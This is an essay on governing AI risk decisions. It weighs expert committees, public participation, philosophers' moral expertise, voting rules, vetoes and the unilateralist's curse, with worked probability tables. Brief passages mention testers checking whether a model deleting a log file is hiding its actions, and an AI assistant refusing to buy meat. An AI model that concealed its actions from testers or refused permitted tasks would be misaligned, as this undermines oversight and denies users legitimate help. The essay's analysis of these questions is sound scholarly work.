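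In the spring, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, would arrive in 2050. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Panelists were asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, so their answers are partly predictions about the panel. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it had already revised how it reported another result after readers pointed out a similar problem.

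The forecasts differ partly because they predict different milestones and partly because the forecasters disagree, though they follow the same news and often know one another. On the shortest forecast, a committee that began work now would have about a year before its subject changed completely. On Erdil's median forecast, it would have about fourteen years, long enough to commission research, see which rules failed and rewrite them.

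### Feedback without a catastrophe

Drug regulators learn from the drugs they approve. When one turns out to harm patients, doctors report it, and the regulator can change its requirements for later drugs. AI developers learn in a similar way on a small scale. They can plant a fault in a model and see whether their monitoring catches it. They also learn from incidents outside tests, as OpenAI learned about its agents from the break-in at Hugging Face.

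The worst outcomes have no past cases to learn from, and a committee couldn't wait for one. Engineers in other fields can rely on theory instead. A structural engineer can calculate the load on a bridge that nobody has built, because the same physics applies to existing bridges. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found nothing comparable for AI. Researchers could not explain how general-purpose models reached their outputs, and no technique gave a quantitative guarantee of safety. The report also states that its experts "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

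Technologists are well qualified to tell a government what current models can do and which tests a company has skipped, which is much of the work of assessing risk. They have weak grounds for claiming to know how likely a catastrophe is, or how many months of delay would prevent one, and the strictest precautions depend on those judgments. Other people have even weaker grounds. If nobody knows much, combining several people's judgments might help, and there is a mathematical argument for this.

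### Condorcet's theorem and shared mistakes

The French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It covers a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. The theorem assumes that all members have the same chance of being right and that their mistakes are independent. If each member's chance is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. The majority becomes more reliably wrong as the group grows if each member's chance is below one half.

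If nine experts are each independently right 70% of the time, a committee of them that decides by majority vote is right about 90% of the time, 20 percentage points more than any one member. The majority is right when at least five members are. There are 126 ways to choose which five are right, each with a probability of 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴, so the chance of exactly five is about 17%. The chances of six, seven, eight and nine add another 73%.

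If 1,001 citizens are each right 55% of the time, about 551 of them will be right on average, and chance usually moves that number by only about 16 either way. A majority needs 501, so the crowd is right more than 99.9% of the time and easily beats the nine experts. But if each citizen's accuracy is just seven percentage points lower, at 48%, the average falls to about 480 and the majority is right only about 10% of the time.

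Condorcet's jury theorem supports majority voting only if voters are more likely to be right than wrong, and nobody can say whether the average citizen is right 55% of the time or 48% on a question such as whether a model is dangerous enough to stop. The theorem also doesn't automatically favor the public, since supporters of expert rule can apply it to a larger committee of experts, as Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. They add that voting can find the right answer only if there is one. The question of how fast a model improves has a right answer, but the question of how much risk is acceptable may not.

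These sums depend mainly on the assumption that the experts' mistakes are unconnected, and Steingrüber and Baum say that real cases almost never satisfy it. AI researchers read the same papers, learn from the same few teachers and rely on the same tests. Suppose that each of the nine experts accepts the prevailing view in the field half the time and makes up their own mind the other half. If the prevailing view and each expert's own judgment are both right 70% of the time, every expert is still right 70% of the time.

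The majority is right 99% of the time when the prevailing view is right, but only 17% of the time when that view is wrong, because too many members have made the same mistake. Overall, the committee is right about 75% of the time, and its advantage over a single expert has fallen from 20 percentage points to five.

When experts share a prevailing view, adding more of them makes the group slightly less likely to be right. A smaller group can sometimes be right by chance when that view is wrong, but a group of 1,001 cannot, so it is right only as often as the prevailing view is.

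| Group | How often each member is right | Majority right, if mistakes are independent | Majority right, if members follow a shared view half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 experts | 70% | 90% | 75% |
| 1,001 experts | 70% | over 99.9% | 70% |
| 1,001 citizens | 55% | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 1,001 citizens | 48% | 10% | 48% |

The figure of one half is invented, but the problem is real. In the 2022 tournament, the experts and superforecasters underestimated AI on the same four questions. One critic noted that four of the seven earlier estimates in the briefing material on AI risk were exactly 5%, and suspected that the experts had stayed close to that number. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the formula that extended the current trend.

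Citizens share sources too, and the table shows that this hurts them more than it hurts the experts. If 1,001 citizens are each right 55% of the time but half their opinions come from the same few programs, the size of the crowd doesn't make up for the shared sources, and the nine experts do better.

### Diverse groups and the people who judge experts

If shared mistakes are the problem, a committee might do better with members who think differently, even if some of them know less. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore defends democracy mainly by arguing that groups whose members approach a problem in different ways can outperform experts. Since nobody can say in advance which way of thinking a political problem will need, she considers it safest to include everyone, or a random sample. She and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, have since proposed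 an assembly on AI.

Landemore relies on a result from Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). Hong and Page simulated a search for the highest of 2,000 numbers arranged in a circle. Each simulated solver could check only certain distances ahead, such as three, seven and eleven places. It moved to any higher number it found and stopped when it found none. In a group, the next solver then started where the last one had stopped. Groups picked at random did better on average than groups of the best individual solvers, because the best solvers tended to check similar distances and so got stuck in the same places.

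Hong and Page also proved, roughly, that if a pool of solvers is large enough, a random group of a suitable size will beat an equally large group of the best individual solvers. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best answer alone, but that for any answer short of the best, somebody in the pool can improve on it.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is close to trivial because its assumptions already contain its conclusion. A big enough random group is bound to include someone who can make the next improvement, so it never gets stuck. In a very large pool, the "best" group consists of copies of the single best solver, who does get stuck. Real committees aren't made up of identical members, and a real assembly can't count on including someone who can make every next improvement.

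The theorem is also hard to apply to AI because its solvers can all recognize which answer has the higher number. People choosing between a 14-day wait and a 90-day wait have no such number, so even if one of them had the better answer, the others might not accept it.

The simulation still illustrates a more modest point without the theorem, that people with the same training miss the same things. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters thought a major AI accident would most likely come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Engineers who run power grids know things about infrastructure errors that few AI researchers do. That is a good reason to put grid engineers on the committee, but it gives little reason to include people chosen by lot.

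One can argue for including lay people without claiming that they can solve technical problems. Jurors with no medical training decide malpractice cases after hearing doctors contradict each other. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed the evidence an outsider can use to judge between experts: how well each answers the other's arguments, which of them other experts support, how people who assess experts rate them, what interests they have, and how often they have been right.

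Some of this would help with the dispute over AI research. A citizen could see that Google was assessing itself while METR was assessing somebody else's company, and that Kavukcuoglu had described DeepMind's progress differently a few weeks after its report. Counting supporters would help less, because ten experts who share a prevailing view may provide little more evidence than one, and experts' past accuracy would help least with the largest risks.

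Judging the precautions also requires access to the evidence, which most experts lack, as the public does. Because of Anthropic's redactions, neither an AI professor at another institution nor a juror could check METR's estimate. Whoever sets the precautions would need a legal right to see the redacted material, and a legislature could give that right to a panel of citizens as easily as to a committee of technologists.

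## Whether philosophers can say how much risk is acceptable

Even if the committee obtained all the redacted evidence and its technologists agreed on what it showed, the committee would still have to decide how safe is safe enough and whose losses count. Testing a model cannot settle either question, so supporters of a single expert body put philosophers on it.

### The price of a year's delay

In a hypothetical case, if superintelligence were delayed by a year, 10 million people (an illustrative figure) would die of diseases that AI medicine could have cured, but the extra year of safety research would lower the chance of human extinction by some amount.

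If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the delay, which would lead to 10 million deaths, saves more lives than it loses, on average, when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points (10 million divided by 8 billion). If a trillion future people count too, a reduction of 0.001 percentage points is enough.

A third person might count years of life instead of lives. If AI medicine would have given each patient 15 more years, patients lose 150 million years to the delay. If extinction would take 40 years from the average living person, the total loss would be 320 billion years. The delay is then justified if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.047 percentage points.

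| What counts | Smallest reduction that justifies the delay | Decision if the delay lowers the risk by 0.1 points | Decision if it lowers the risk by 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of the 8 billion people now alive | 0.125 points | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Remaining years of those 8 billion | 0.047 points | Delay | Go ahead |
| Lives of a trillion future people | 0.001 points | Delay | Delay |

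With better science, the committee might one day learn whether the reduction is 0.1 or 0.01 points, but people who agree on every fact can still disagree about what to count.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates how launching superintelligence would affect the life expectancy of people now alive. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that with superintelligence they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it now instead of never raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

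A gain in life expectancy doesn't make a gamble acceptable, though. At a risk of 97%, everyone would be trading 40 fairly secure years for a 3% chance of 1,400. That averages 42 years, but few people would accept. Bostrom allows for this in a later version of the model by valuing extra years less the longer a life already is. He also allows for waiting while safety research reduces the danger. In his basic model of timing, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and safety research goes slowly.

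Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the paper. He included them in 2003, which is the main reason his result then was different. He concluded that for a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, reducing risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Even people now alive have conflicting interests. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want superintelligence soon than people who are young and comfortable. A committee of healthy professionals would have less to lose from a delay than many of the people it decided for. Bostrom adds that his models don't by themselves imply any particular policy.

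### How values get into the evidence

Philosophers of science have long doubted that technologists can fully separate reporting the odds from deciding how much risk is acceptable. Their doubt rests on inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis.

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison should require much stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had not insisted on being surer.

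Critics replied that a scientist can report, without accepting any hypothesis, that the drug is safe with a probability of, say, 99%, and let a regulator decide whether that is enough. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is the right one, which takes the same kind of judgment. This is the weakest part of his argument, since a scientist can report a range of probabilities and explain the doubts. Katie Steele, in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012), concedes that the critics were right about Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

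The philosopher Heather Douglas gave a stronger reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argued that scientists make value judgments well before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists tested whether dioxin, a pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumors. The seven who evaluated them in 1990, at the paper industry's request, disagreed about how to classify some of the growths and took a majority vote.

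A pathologist who classes every doubtful growth as harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then permit too much dioxin. Classing them all as cancer will raise false alarms, and industry may pay for needless controls. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally keep such leanings from distorting the comparison, but it couldn't here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers. A regulator who saw only the final count would not know which way the pathologists had leaned.

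People who test AI models face similar choices. If a model deletes a log file during a test, it may be hiding what it did or just tidying up, and the tester has to classify it as one or the other. Testers also have to choose how many runs to do. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of a hundred, a tester who runs it 50 times has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 300 runs to cut that chance to 5%. Whether 5% is low enough depends on whether the fault would leak a password or help someone make a biological weapon.

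Technologists who only assess risks will therefore bring some of their own values into the assessment, even if a legislature sets the standard. They can make those values visible by publishing their rules for doubtful cases and showing how the result would change under different rules. Rudner similarly thought scientists should be precise about the value judgments they were making, and that they would eventually need a science of ethics to work out which ones to make. He expected that science to take many generations even to get properly started.

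### The case for moral expertise

Philosophers don't claim to have completed such a science, but they have some advantages over other people. They train for years to find hidden premises and contradictions in arguments. They know the main positions on questions such as whether future people count, and the objections to each, so they are less likely to reinvent a view that others have already refuted. They are also paid to think about these questions, while most voters have to do so in their spare time.

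Some evidence supports the first advantage. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* cites a study in which philosophers did unusually well on short arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers. Another researcher found that graduate students in philosophy were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than several other groups, including schoolteachers. Training may not always help, since undergraduates who took a 40-hour course in formal logic did no better afterwards on a well-known logic puzzle.

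Someone can be good at evaluating arguments and still reach the wrong moral conclusions. Nobody can check philosophers' answers about acceptable risk the way they would check arithmetic, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs of expertise, such as whether philosophers come to agree and whether their judgments stay the same when irrelevant details change.

### Philosophers' disagreements

The 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers' views received 1,785 completed responses, from 23% of those invited. When asked about general theories of ethics, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics (which starts from good character), 32% towards deontology (which starts from duties) and 31% towards consequentialism (which judges acts by their results). Some chose more than one.

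The calculations about a year's delay are consequentialist, since they only add up lives. A deontologist might say that a company may not expose people to a risk of death without their consent, however many patients its product would save. The committee's philosophers could therefore disagree about whether to do the calculations at all, before they considered whose lives to count.

They might also disagree about what they were looking for. In the survey, 62% favored moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, and 26% rejected it. They are divided over the argument from inductive risk too. Asked about ideal scientific reasoning, 44% said it necessarily involves values such as ethical ones, 18% said it is necessarily free of them, and 31% said it can be either.

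Philosophers agree more on some practical questions. About 82% thought abortion in the first three months permissible, and 75% thought capital punishment impermissible. But 53% preferred socialism and 30% capitalism, so some of the agreement may come from shared politics rather than expertise. Philosophers also don't seem to agree more over time. Among those who had also answered the survey in 2009, support for most positions had shifted by less than two percentage points.

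One school of philosophers may still be right, but an outsider can't identify it by deferring to the profession as a whole. Whoever appointed the committee would have to choose among the schools, and that choice could largely settle the question of delay.

### Order effects and wording

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether the order in which philosophers read moral puzzles affected their judgments. They found that order affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected two other groups.

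In 2015 they published a second experiment, designed to give expertise a better chance to make a difference. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each read two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one version, someone flips a switch that sends the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other, someone either pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path or drops a person there through a trapdoor. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad.

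Of those who read about the switch first, 24% gave switching and pushing the same rating, compared with 45% of those who read about pushing first. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, the share who rated their two cases the same was 26% in one order and 56% in the other. That comparison included only 99 people, so it doesn't show that the order affects ethicists more than other philosophers, but it gives no sign that it affects them less.

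The other part of the experiment is closer to a decision about AI. Participants read about a disease that would kill 800 people, or a nuclear accident that would kill 600, and chose between a safe program and a gamble. For the disease, the safe program would certainly save 200 people, and the gamble had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Other participants read the same options described by how many people would die. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described deaths and 32% when they described people saved, compared with 83% and 43% of non-philosophers.

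A briefing could tell a committee that delaying superintelligence would let 10 million people die, or describe the same choice by saying that going ahead would save 10 million. If the committee's philosophers resembled the ones in the experiment, whoever drafted the briefing might influence the decision more than the philosophers' theories would.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to think about other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering, but this didn't reduce the order effects. Philosophers who called themselves experts on these puzzles did no better. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later research confirmed the order effects.

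These experiments are limited evidence of how a committee would judge. The participants answered alone, usually in a minute or two, with nobody's life at stake, whereas committee members could argue for months and read the options in both wordings. The effects on general principles were also less consistent. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who had read the cases in one order later said that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who had read them in the other order. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A philosopher who reasons from a principle may therefore be steadier than one who reacts to a case. Non-philosophers were just as easily swayed, so the results count against giving philosophers special authority but don't support relying on the public instead.

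### Steingrüber and Baum on the gap in justification

If philosophers can't show that their answer is right, someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Steingrüber and Baum examine this problem for the values that developers build into AI systems. They compare epistocracy, in which experts on values decide, with democratic approaches, in which the people affected decide.

Steingrüber and Baum begin with the fact that reasonable people disagree about what matters, how much it matters, and whether such questions have a single right answer. Proof that a rule was correct would justify imposing it on people who disliked it. Nobody has such proof, which leaves what Steingrüber and Baum call a justificatory gap, and anyone who imposes a rule needs some other reason why people should accept it.

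Democratic approaches try to justify a rule about acceptable risk by giving everyone it affects a say in it, even though nobody has proved the rule right. One defense is that the public chooses better, either because people know their own interests or because of Condorcet's jury theorem. Steingrüber and Baum think supporters would still have to show this and account for cases in which people seem to vote against their interests. They find it more promising to argue that experts who impose contested values coerce people without justification.

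Steingrüber and Baum then raise several difficulties for that argument. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat, its owner is hardly coerced if another assistant will do it, so experts could avoid coercion by making sure people had several differently designed AIs to choose from. Democratic procedures also rest on values, such as equal votes, that somebody might reasonably reject, and a vote can't justify the rules of voting without circular reasoning. What everyone can agree on may also be too little to regulate AI effectively. They conclude that experts and the public may each be insufficient alone, and that a mixture may work best, at least for some uses.

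Safety precautions have the same gap in justification, because nobody can prove that 0.125 percentage points is the right threshold and 0.001 the wrong one. Offering people a choice of AIs does not work as a solution here. Someone who dislikes one assistant can use another, but nobody can opt out of human extinction, and a dying patient can't opt out of a worldwide delay. Whatever the committee decided, it would impose a risk on people who had not agreed to it.

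Experts might still try to justify a decision with a rule for handling moral uncertainty. Steingrüber and Baum discuss one called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", under which the decision-maker gives each moral view a weight and chooses the option with the highest weighted total. Suppose a year's delay lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. On average, that saves 800,000 lives if only present people count, and about 100 million if a trillion future people also count. A committee that gave the first view a weight of 90% and the second 10% would calculate that the delay saves about 10.7 million lives, slightly more than the 10 million lost to the delay.

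The rule would require the delay even though the committee was 90% sure of a view that opposes it. Some philosophers would accept that, because the stakes are so much higher if the other view is right. Others would think the rule lets whichever view involves the highest stakes decide almost everything. The committee would also have to justify the weights, so the disagreement would continue over those.

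Thin agreement is a more serious problem for some precautions than for others. People with very different values could probably agree that no company should take a 50% chance of killing everyone, but they are much less likely to agree on whether the waiting period for a new model should be 14 days or 90.

The public's answer depends on how people are asked. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that no collective will exists independently of the procedure for finding it. An ordinary opinion poll collects quick reactions to options the pollster has chosen. In a deliberative poll, a sample of people learn about an issue and discuss it before answering. Their answers suggest what a better-informed public might think, but most of the public has not done that thinking. Anyone who used either method to find out how much AI risk people would accept would have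 to decide what to tell them and how to word the question.

### Philosophers as advisers

Philosophers could help with that by setting out the options and exposing errors. They could show a legislature that the threshold for a year's delay changes 125-fold depending on one assumption about who counts. They could point out the inconsistency if a company's chief executive counted trillions of future people when describing the benefits of AI but only present people when describing the dangers. They could also insist that every briefing describe a choice in terms of both lives lost and lives saved.

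People can benefit from this kind of help without trusting the philosopher, because once someone points out a contradiction, others can see it for themselves.

Steingrüber and Baum suggest that the public could list the reasons that matter, and experts could then add any the public had missed or veto some. A veto would give philosophers much more power than the right to add reasons, because they disagree about what counts as a mistake. For example, one philosopher might veto the interests of people who will never exist if humanity dies out, while another would think it a mistake to exclude them.

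The best argument for giving philosophers a deciding vote is that ministers can easily ignore advice. A law requiring ministers to answer philosophers' objections in public would deal with that problem and have far fewer drawbacks. A vote would also give philosophers the final say on how to weigh one group's losses against another's, and there is little evidence that they do this better than other people.

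Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. A surgeon knows the odds better than the patient does, and a medical ethicist may have thought harder about such choices, but neither has the right to consent for the patient. Superintelligence would be a single operation on 8 billion patients who don't all want the same thing, so they would have to find a way to decide together.

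## Whether wider participation leads to gridlock or worse decisions

Supporters of a single expert body expect that if governments, companies and the public decided together, they would either fail to agree or settle for a weak compromise. How likely that is depends on the kind of participation, since the word can mean being heard, having a vote or having a veto.

If a company is partway through training a model that speeds up its own research, a patients' group might tell the decision-makers how many of its members could die during a delay. The decision-makers have to listen, but they can still decide against the group. A country with a vote on the training run can affect the result but may be outvoted, whereas one with a veto can block the decision alone.

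Wider participation can cause gridlock if even a few participants have vetoes, but it seldom does if they only have votes. Consulting people without giving them a vote or a veto can't cause gridlock, because the decision doesn't need their agreement. Consultation does take time, but a deadline can limit the delay.

### How vetoes add up

Suppose a proposed precaution is good, and each party has a 95% chance of accepting it, whatever the others do. If ten parties all have to accept, the chance of agreement is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 40 parties it is 13%. With 193, the number of states in the United Nations, it is about one in 20,000. For the chance to return to 60%, each of the 193 would have to be 99.7% likely to accept.

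If a simple majority is enough, agreement is nearly certain in all three cases. Even with ten parties, a majority fails to form only about six times in 100,000. Adding parties therefore has little effect on the chance of agreement unless each one can veto the decision, in which case agreement soon becomes unlikely.

The same is true of experts. A committee of nine technologists and philosophers who all had to agree would adopt the good precaution only 63% of the time. The UN appoints groups of governmental experts to advise the Secretary-General on new weapons issues, and by custom every member must agree to any substantive recommendation. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) reports that one expert's objection has sometimes prevented agreement on a substantive report. These experts increasingly act as negotiators for their governments,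 so independent scientists might do better, but they would have the same difficulty if each could block the rest.

In practice, parties don't decide independently, and this often makes agreement easier. If the 193 states followed the lead of ten blocs, the chance of agreement would return to 60%. Parties can also win over an objector with a concession, though this may remove the part of the rule that mattered.

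Vetoes stop bad rules as well as good ones. If each of ten parties independently has a 50% chance of accepting a bad rule, a majority will accept it 38% of the time, but all ten will accept it only about 0.1% of the time. Gridlock now helps the developer because training doesn't need permission, but it would hold the developer back if training did. A person worried mainly about catastrophe should therefore want few parties to be able to veto precautions and many to be able to veto exemptions from them.

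### The cost of deciding and the cost of losing

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out how many members of a group should have to agree to a decision. They imagined someone who must weigh two drawbacks when choosing the group's decision rule, without knowing which side they would be on in later disputes.

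Buchanan and Tullock describe two costs of making decisions as a group. The first, which they call external costs, is the harm that other people's decisions do to a person. It falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero when everyone must, since anyone can then refuse a decision that would hurt them. The second is the cost of reaching a decision, which rises as more people have to agree, very steeply near unanimity. If a group needs only some of its members, it can ignore one who demands too much and turn to somebody else. If it needs all of them, each can withhold consent to get a large concession. Buchanan and Tullock include in this second cost the value of agreements that people never reach, so for AI it would include any damage done while the parties argued.

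The best rule has the lowest total cost. Buchanan and Tullock gave no figures, so the ones here are invented to illustrate their model. Let *s* be the share of a 100-member group whose agreement is not needed. Suppose the cost of being outvoted is 100 × *s*, and the cost of deciding is 10 × (1 − *s*)/*s*.

| Members who must agree | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
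| 1 | 99 | 0.1 | 99 |
| 51 | 49 | 10 | 59 |
| 68 | 32 | 21 | 53 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 99 | 1 | 990 | 991 |

The total is lowest when about two-thirds of the members must agree. It is about the same when any one member can act for the group as when 90 must agree. A bare majority is not special, and Buchanan and Tullock thought 51% was not much better than 49%.

Irreversible harm raises the share of members who should have to agree, and urgency lowers it. With these formulas, the best value of *s* is the square root of 10/100, or 0.32, so 68% should have to agree. If being outvoted becomes four times as harmful, because a mistaken decision can't be undone, *s* halves and the share rises to 84%. If delay becomes four times as harmful instead, *s* doubles and 37% is enough. If both happen, the share stays at 68%. An argument that superintelligence is too dangerous to leave to a slow process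 is based on the harm from delay, but the same danger also increases the harm from letting a few people make the wrong decision for everybody.

Buchanan and Tullock thought people would insist on something close to unanimity where a group could severely damage a member, for example by redefining property rights, and would accept looser rules for ordinary public services. Safety precautions also differ in how much harm a wrong decision could do. An unnecessary 60-day halt would deprive people of 60 days of benefits, which matters greatly to some patients but does not settle humanity's future, while the loss from failing to impose a necessary halt could be total. That is a reason to let a small group order short halts. Approving a training run that might be impossible to reverse, or making a ceiling on AI capabilities permanent, should take much wider agreement. A single committee that decided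 all of these alone would apply the same decision rule to each.

A group can also more safely decide with fewer people's agreement when its rules are general. Buchanan and Tullock argued that a group can do less harm to an outvoted member if its decisions apply to everyone alike. For example, an outvoted AI company would lose less from an industry-wide waiting period than from an order to stop its own training while its competitors continued.

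In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock see an "element of truth" in the claim that dictatorships are efficient, because letting one individual make all decisions takes the least time and effort. But people who disagree with that individual then bear the external costs.

Their reasoning is harder to apply when people already know which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged that economic self-interest would not lead a dominant group to choose rules that gave weaker groups an equal part. The US government knows most of the leading AI companies are American, and governments of countries with no such company know they will mostly live with other people's decisions. The model is therefore more useful for finding a fair rule than for predicting which rule powerful governments will accept.

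### The unilateralist's curse

Buchanan and Tullock also imagined a town in which any resident could order repairs to a street and have all taxpayers share the bill. The town would repair its streets too often, because each resident would get the benefit and pay only a fraction of the cost. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) found that a group can do too much of something even when nobody in it is selfish.

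In 1859, a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two wild rabbits from England to Australia, thinking a few would do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and stripped large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but even if all of them had considered the idea and rejected it, one person's misjudgment was enough to cause the damage.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg model a group of *N* people who each want to act only if it would benefit everyone, and who each estimate the benefit separately. If the action is harmful and each person has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose ten developers could each release a dangerous system, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is about 40%, even though every developer is careful and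 well-meaning.

The chance of failure is the same 40% whether ten parties must all approve a good rule or ten developers must all reject a dangerous system. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg count both as cases of the unilateralist's curse, because one member's mistake decides the outcome for the whole group.

The 40% figure depends on the developers' mistakes being independent. If they all relied on the same flawed test, they would all be wrong at once, and the figure would be closer to 5%. Commercial pressure would raise the figure, because a company that expects to profit from a system has a reason to judge it safe.

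Developers could correct for the curse by themselves. Each could ask what it would mean if it were the only one that thought the system safe, and demand stronger evidence before going ahead. In one of the model's examples, someone who would act on any positive estimate when deciding alone should, in a group of four, act only on an estimate at least one standard deviation above zero. But this works only if the least cautious developer does it too, and a company in a commercial race would fall behind a rival if it held back.

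A joint decision is more reliable than letting each developer decide alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg point out that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide for everyone, would remove the curse. In the example of the ten developers, that rule would cut the chance of a mistaken release from 40% to 5%. A majority vote does better because it also checks the tallest person's biases. If the developers make mistakes independently, at least six of the ten would wrongly approve the system only about three times in a million. Shared mistakes would make that figure much higher, and if all ten were always wrong together, it would be 5%, the same as for one person.

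The unilateralist's curse is a good argument for deciding together, but it gives little support for leaving the decision to an expert committee. If everyone judged equally well, choosing the decision-makers by height would work nearly as well. Someone who wants experts to decide has to show separately that they judge better.

Who gets a vote also matters. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg note that a vote among those able to act may be skewed, because people who thought the project was a bad idea never acquired the means to carry it out. A vote among frontier developers would leave out everyone who could have founded an AI company but decided against it. But Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also see some reason to exclude a party that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result.

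National laws only partly solve the problem. If each country decides for itself, the country with the most favorable view of a dangerous system is the most likely to allow it, and the rest of the world shares the consequences. This is the best reason for precautions that apply worldwide.

### One body or several

Countries can share a decision without giving it to one body. Suppose an approving body passes 5% of dangerous systems and blocks 5% of safe ones. Three such bodies whose mistakes are independent could do much better or much worse than one, depending on how many approvals a developer needs.

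| Arrangement | Passes a dangerous system | Blocks a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 5% | 5% |
| Three bodies, one approval needed | 14% | 0.01% |
| Three bodies, two approvals needed | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three bodies, three approvals needed | 0.01% | 14% |

Supporters of a single body are right to object to an arrangement in which one approval is enough. A company refused by two countries could move to a third, so the most lenient regulator would in effect set the rule for the world. But if two approvals out of three are required, approving a dangerous system and blocking a safe one both become about seven times rarer than with one body. Requiring all three approvals makes it very unlikely that a dangerous system will pass, but it also blocks one safe system in seven. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is far worse than a delay might accept that.

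These gains shrink if the three bodies hire people with the same training and use the same tests. The bodies would also compete to hire the few people who can evaluate a frontier model, and every extra team with access to the model is another way for its secrets to leak.

Having several bodies also makes mistakes easier to find, an advantage the table leaves out. When a single committee makes a mistake, there may be no other judgment to compare with its own, so nobody has a particular reason to check it again. If two bodies publish their reasoning and disagree, outsiders know which points to check. For example, it took METR's separate review of Anthropic's risk report to raise doubts about how much the company's safeguards had contributed. With a single body, anyone who wanted to control the decisions would also have only one institution to capture or seize.

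### Consensus in disarmament talks

Diplomats have long made decisions about dangerous technology both with and without vetoes. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the UN's permanent forum for negotiating arms treaties, has 65 member states. Under the UN rules of procedure, it "shall conduct its work and adopt its decisions by consensus."

Consensus is slightly easier to reach than unanimity. Ebo and Prizeman explain that it requires only that no state formally objects, so a state that dislikes parts of a text can record its reservations and let the text through. In other UN forums, states have let a whole agreement pass while announcing that they did not consider themselves bound by certain paragraphs. But any state can still block the whole text by objecting. Mexico told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2024 that this amounted to a veto that served the interests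 of a few states.

The conference last produced a treaty text in 1996, a ban on nuclear tests, and India blocked it. Other states took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote, and it adopted the treaty that September by 158 votes to 3. The conference has since struggled even to agree on what to discuss. A speech published by UN Geneva (2026) praised its members for agreeing on their work within the first two weeks of the 2025 annual session, for the first time since 1996.

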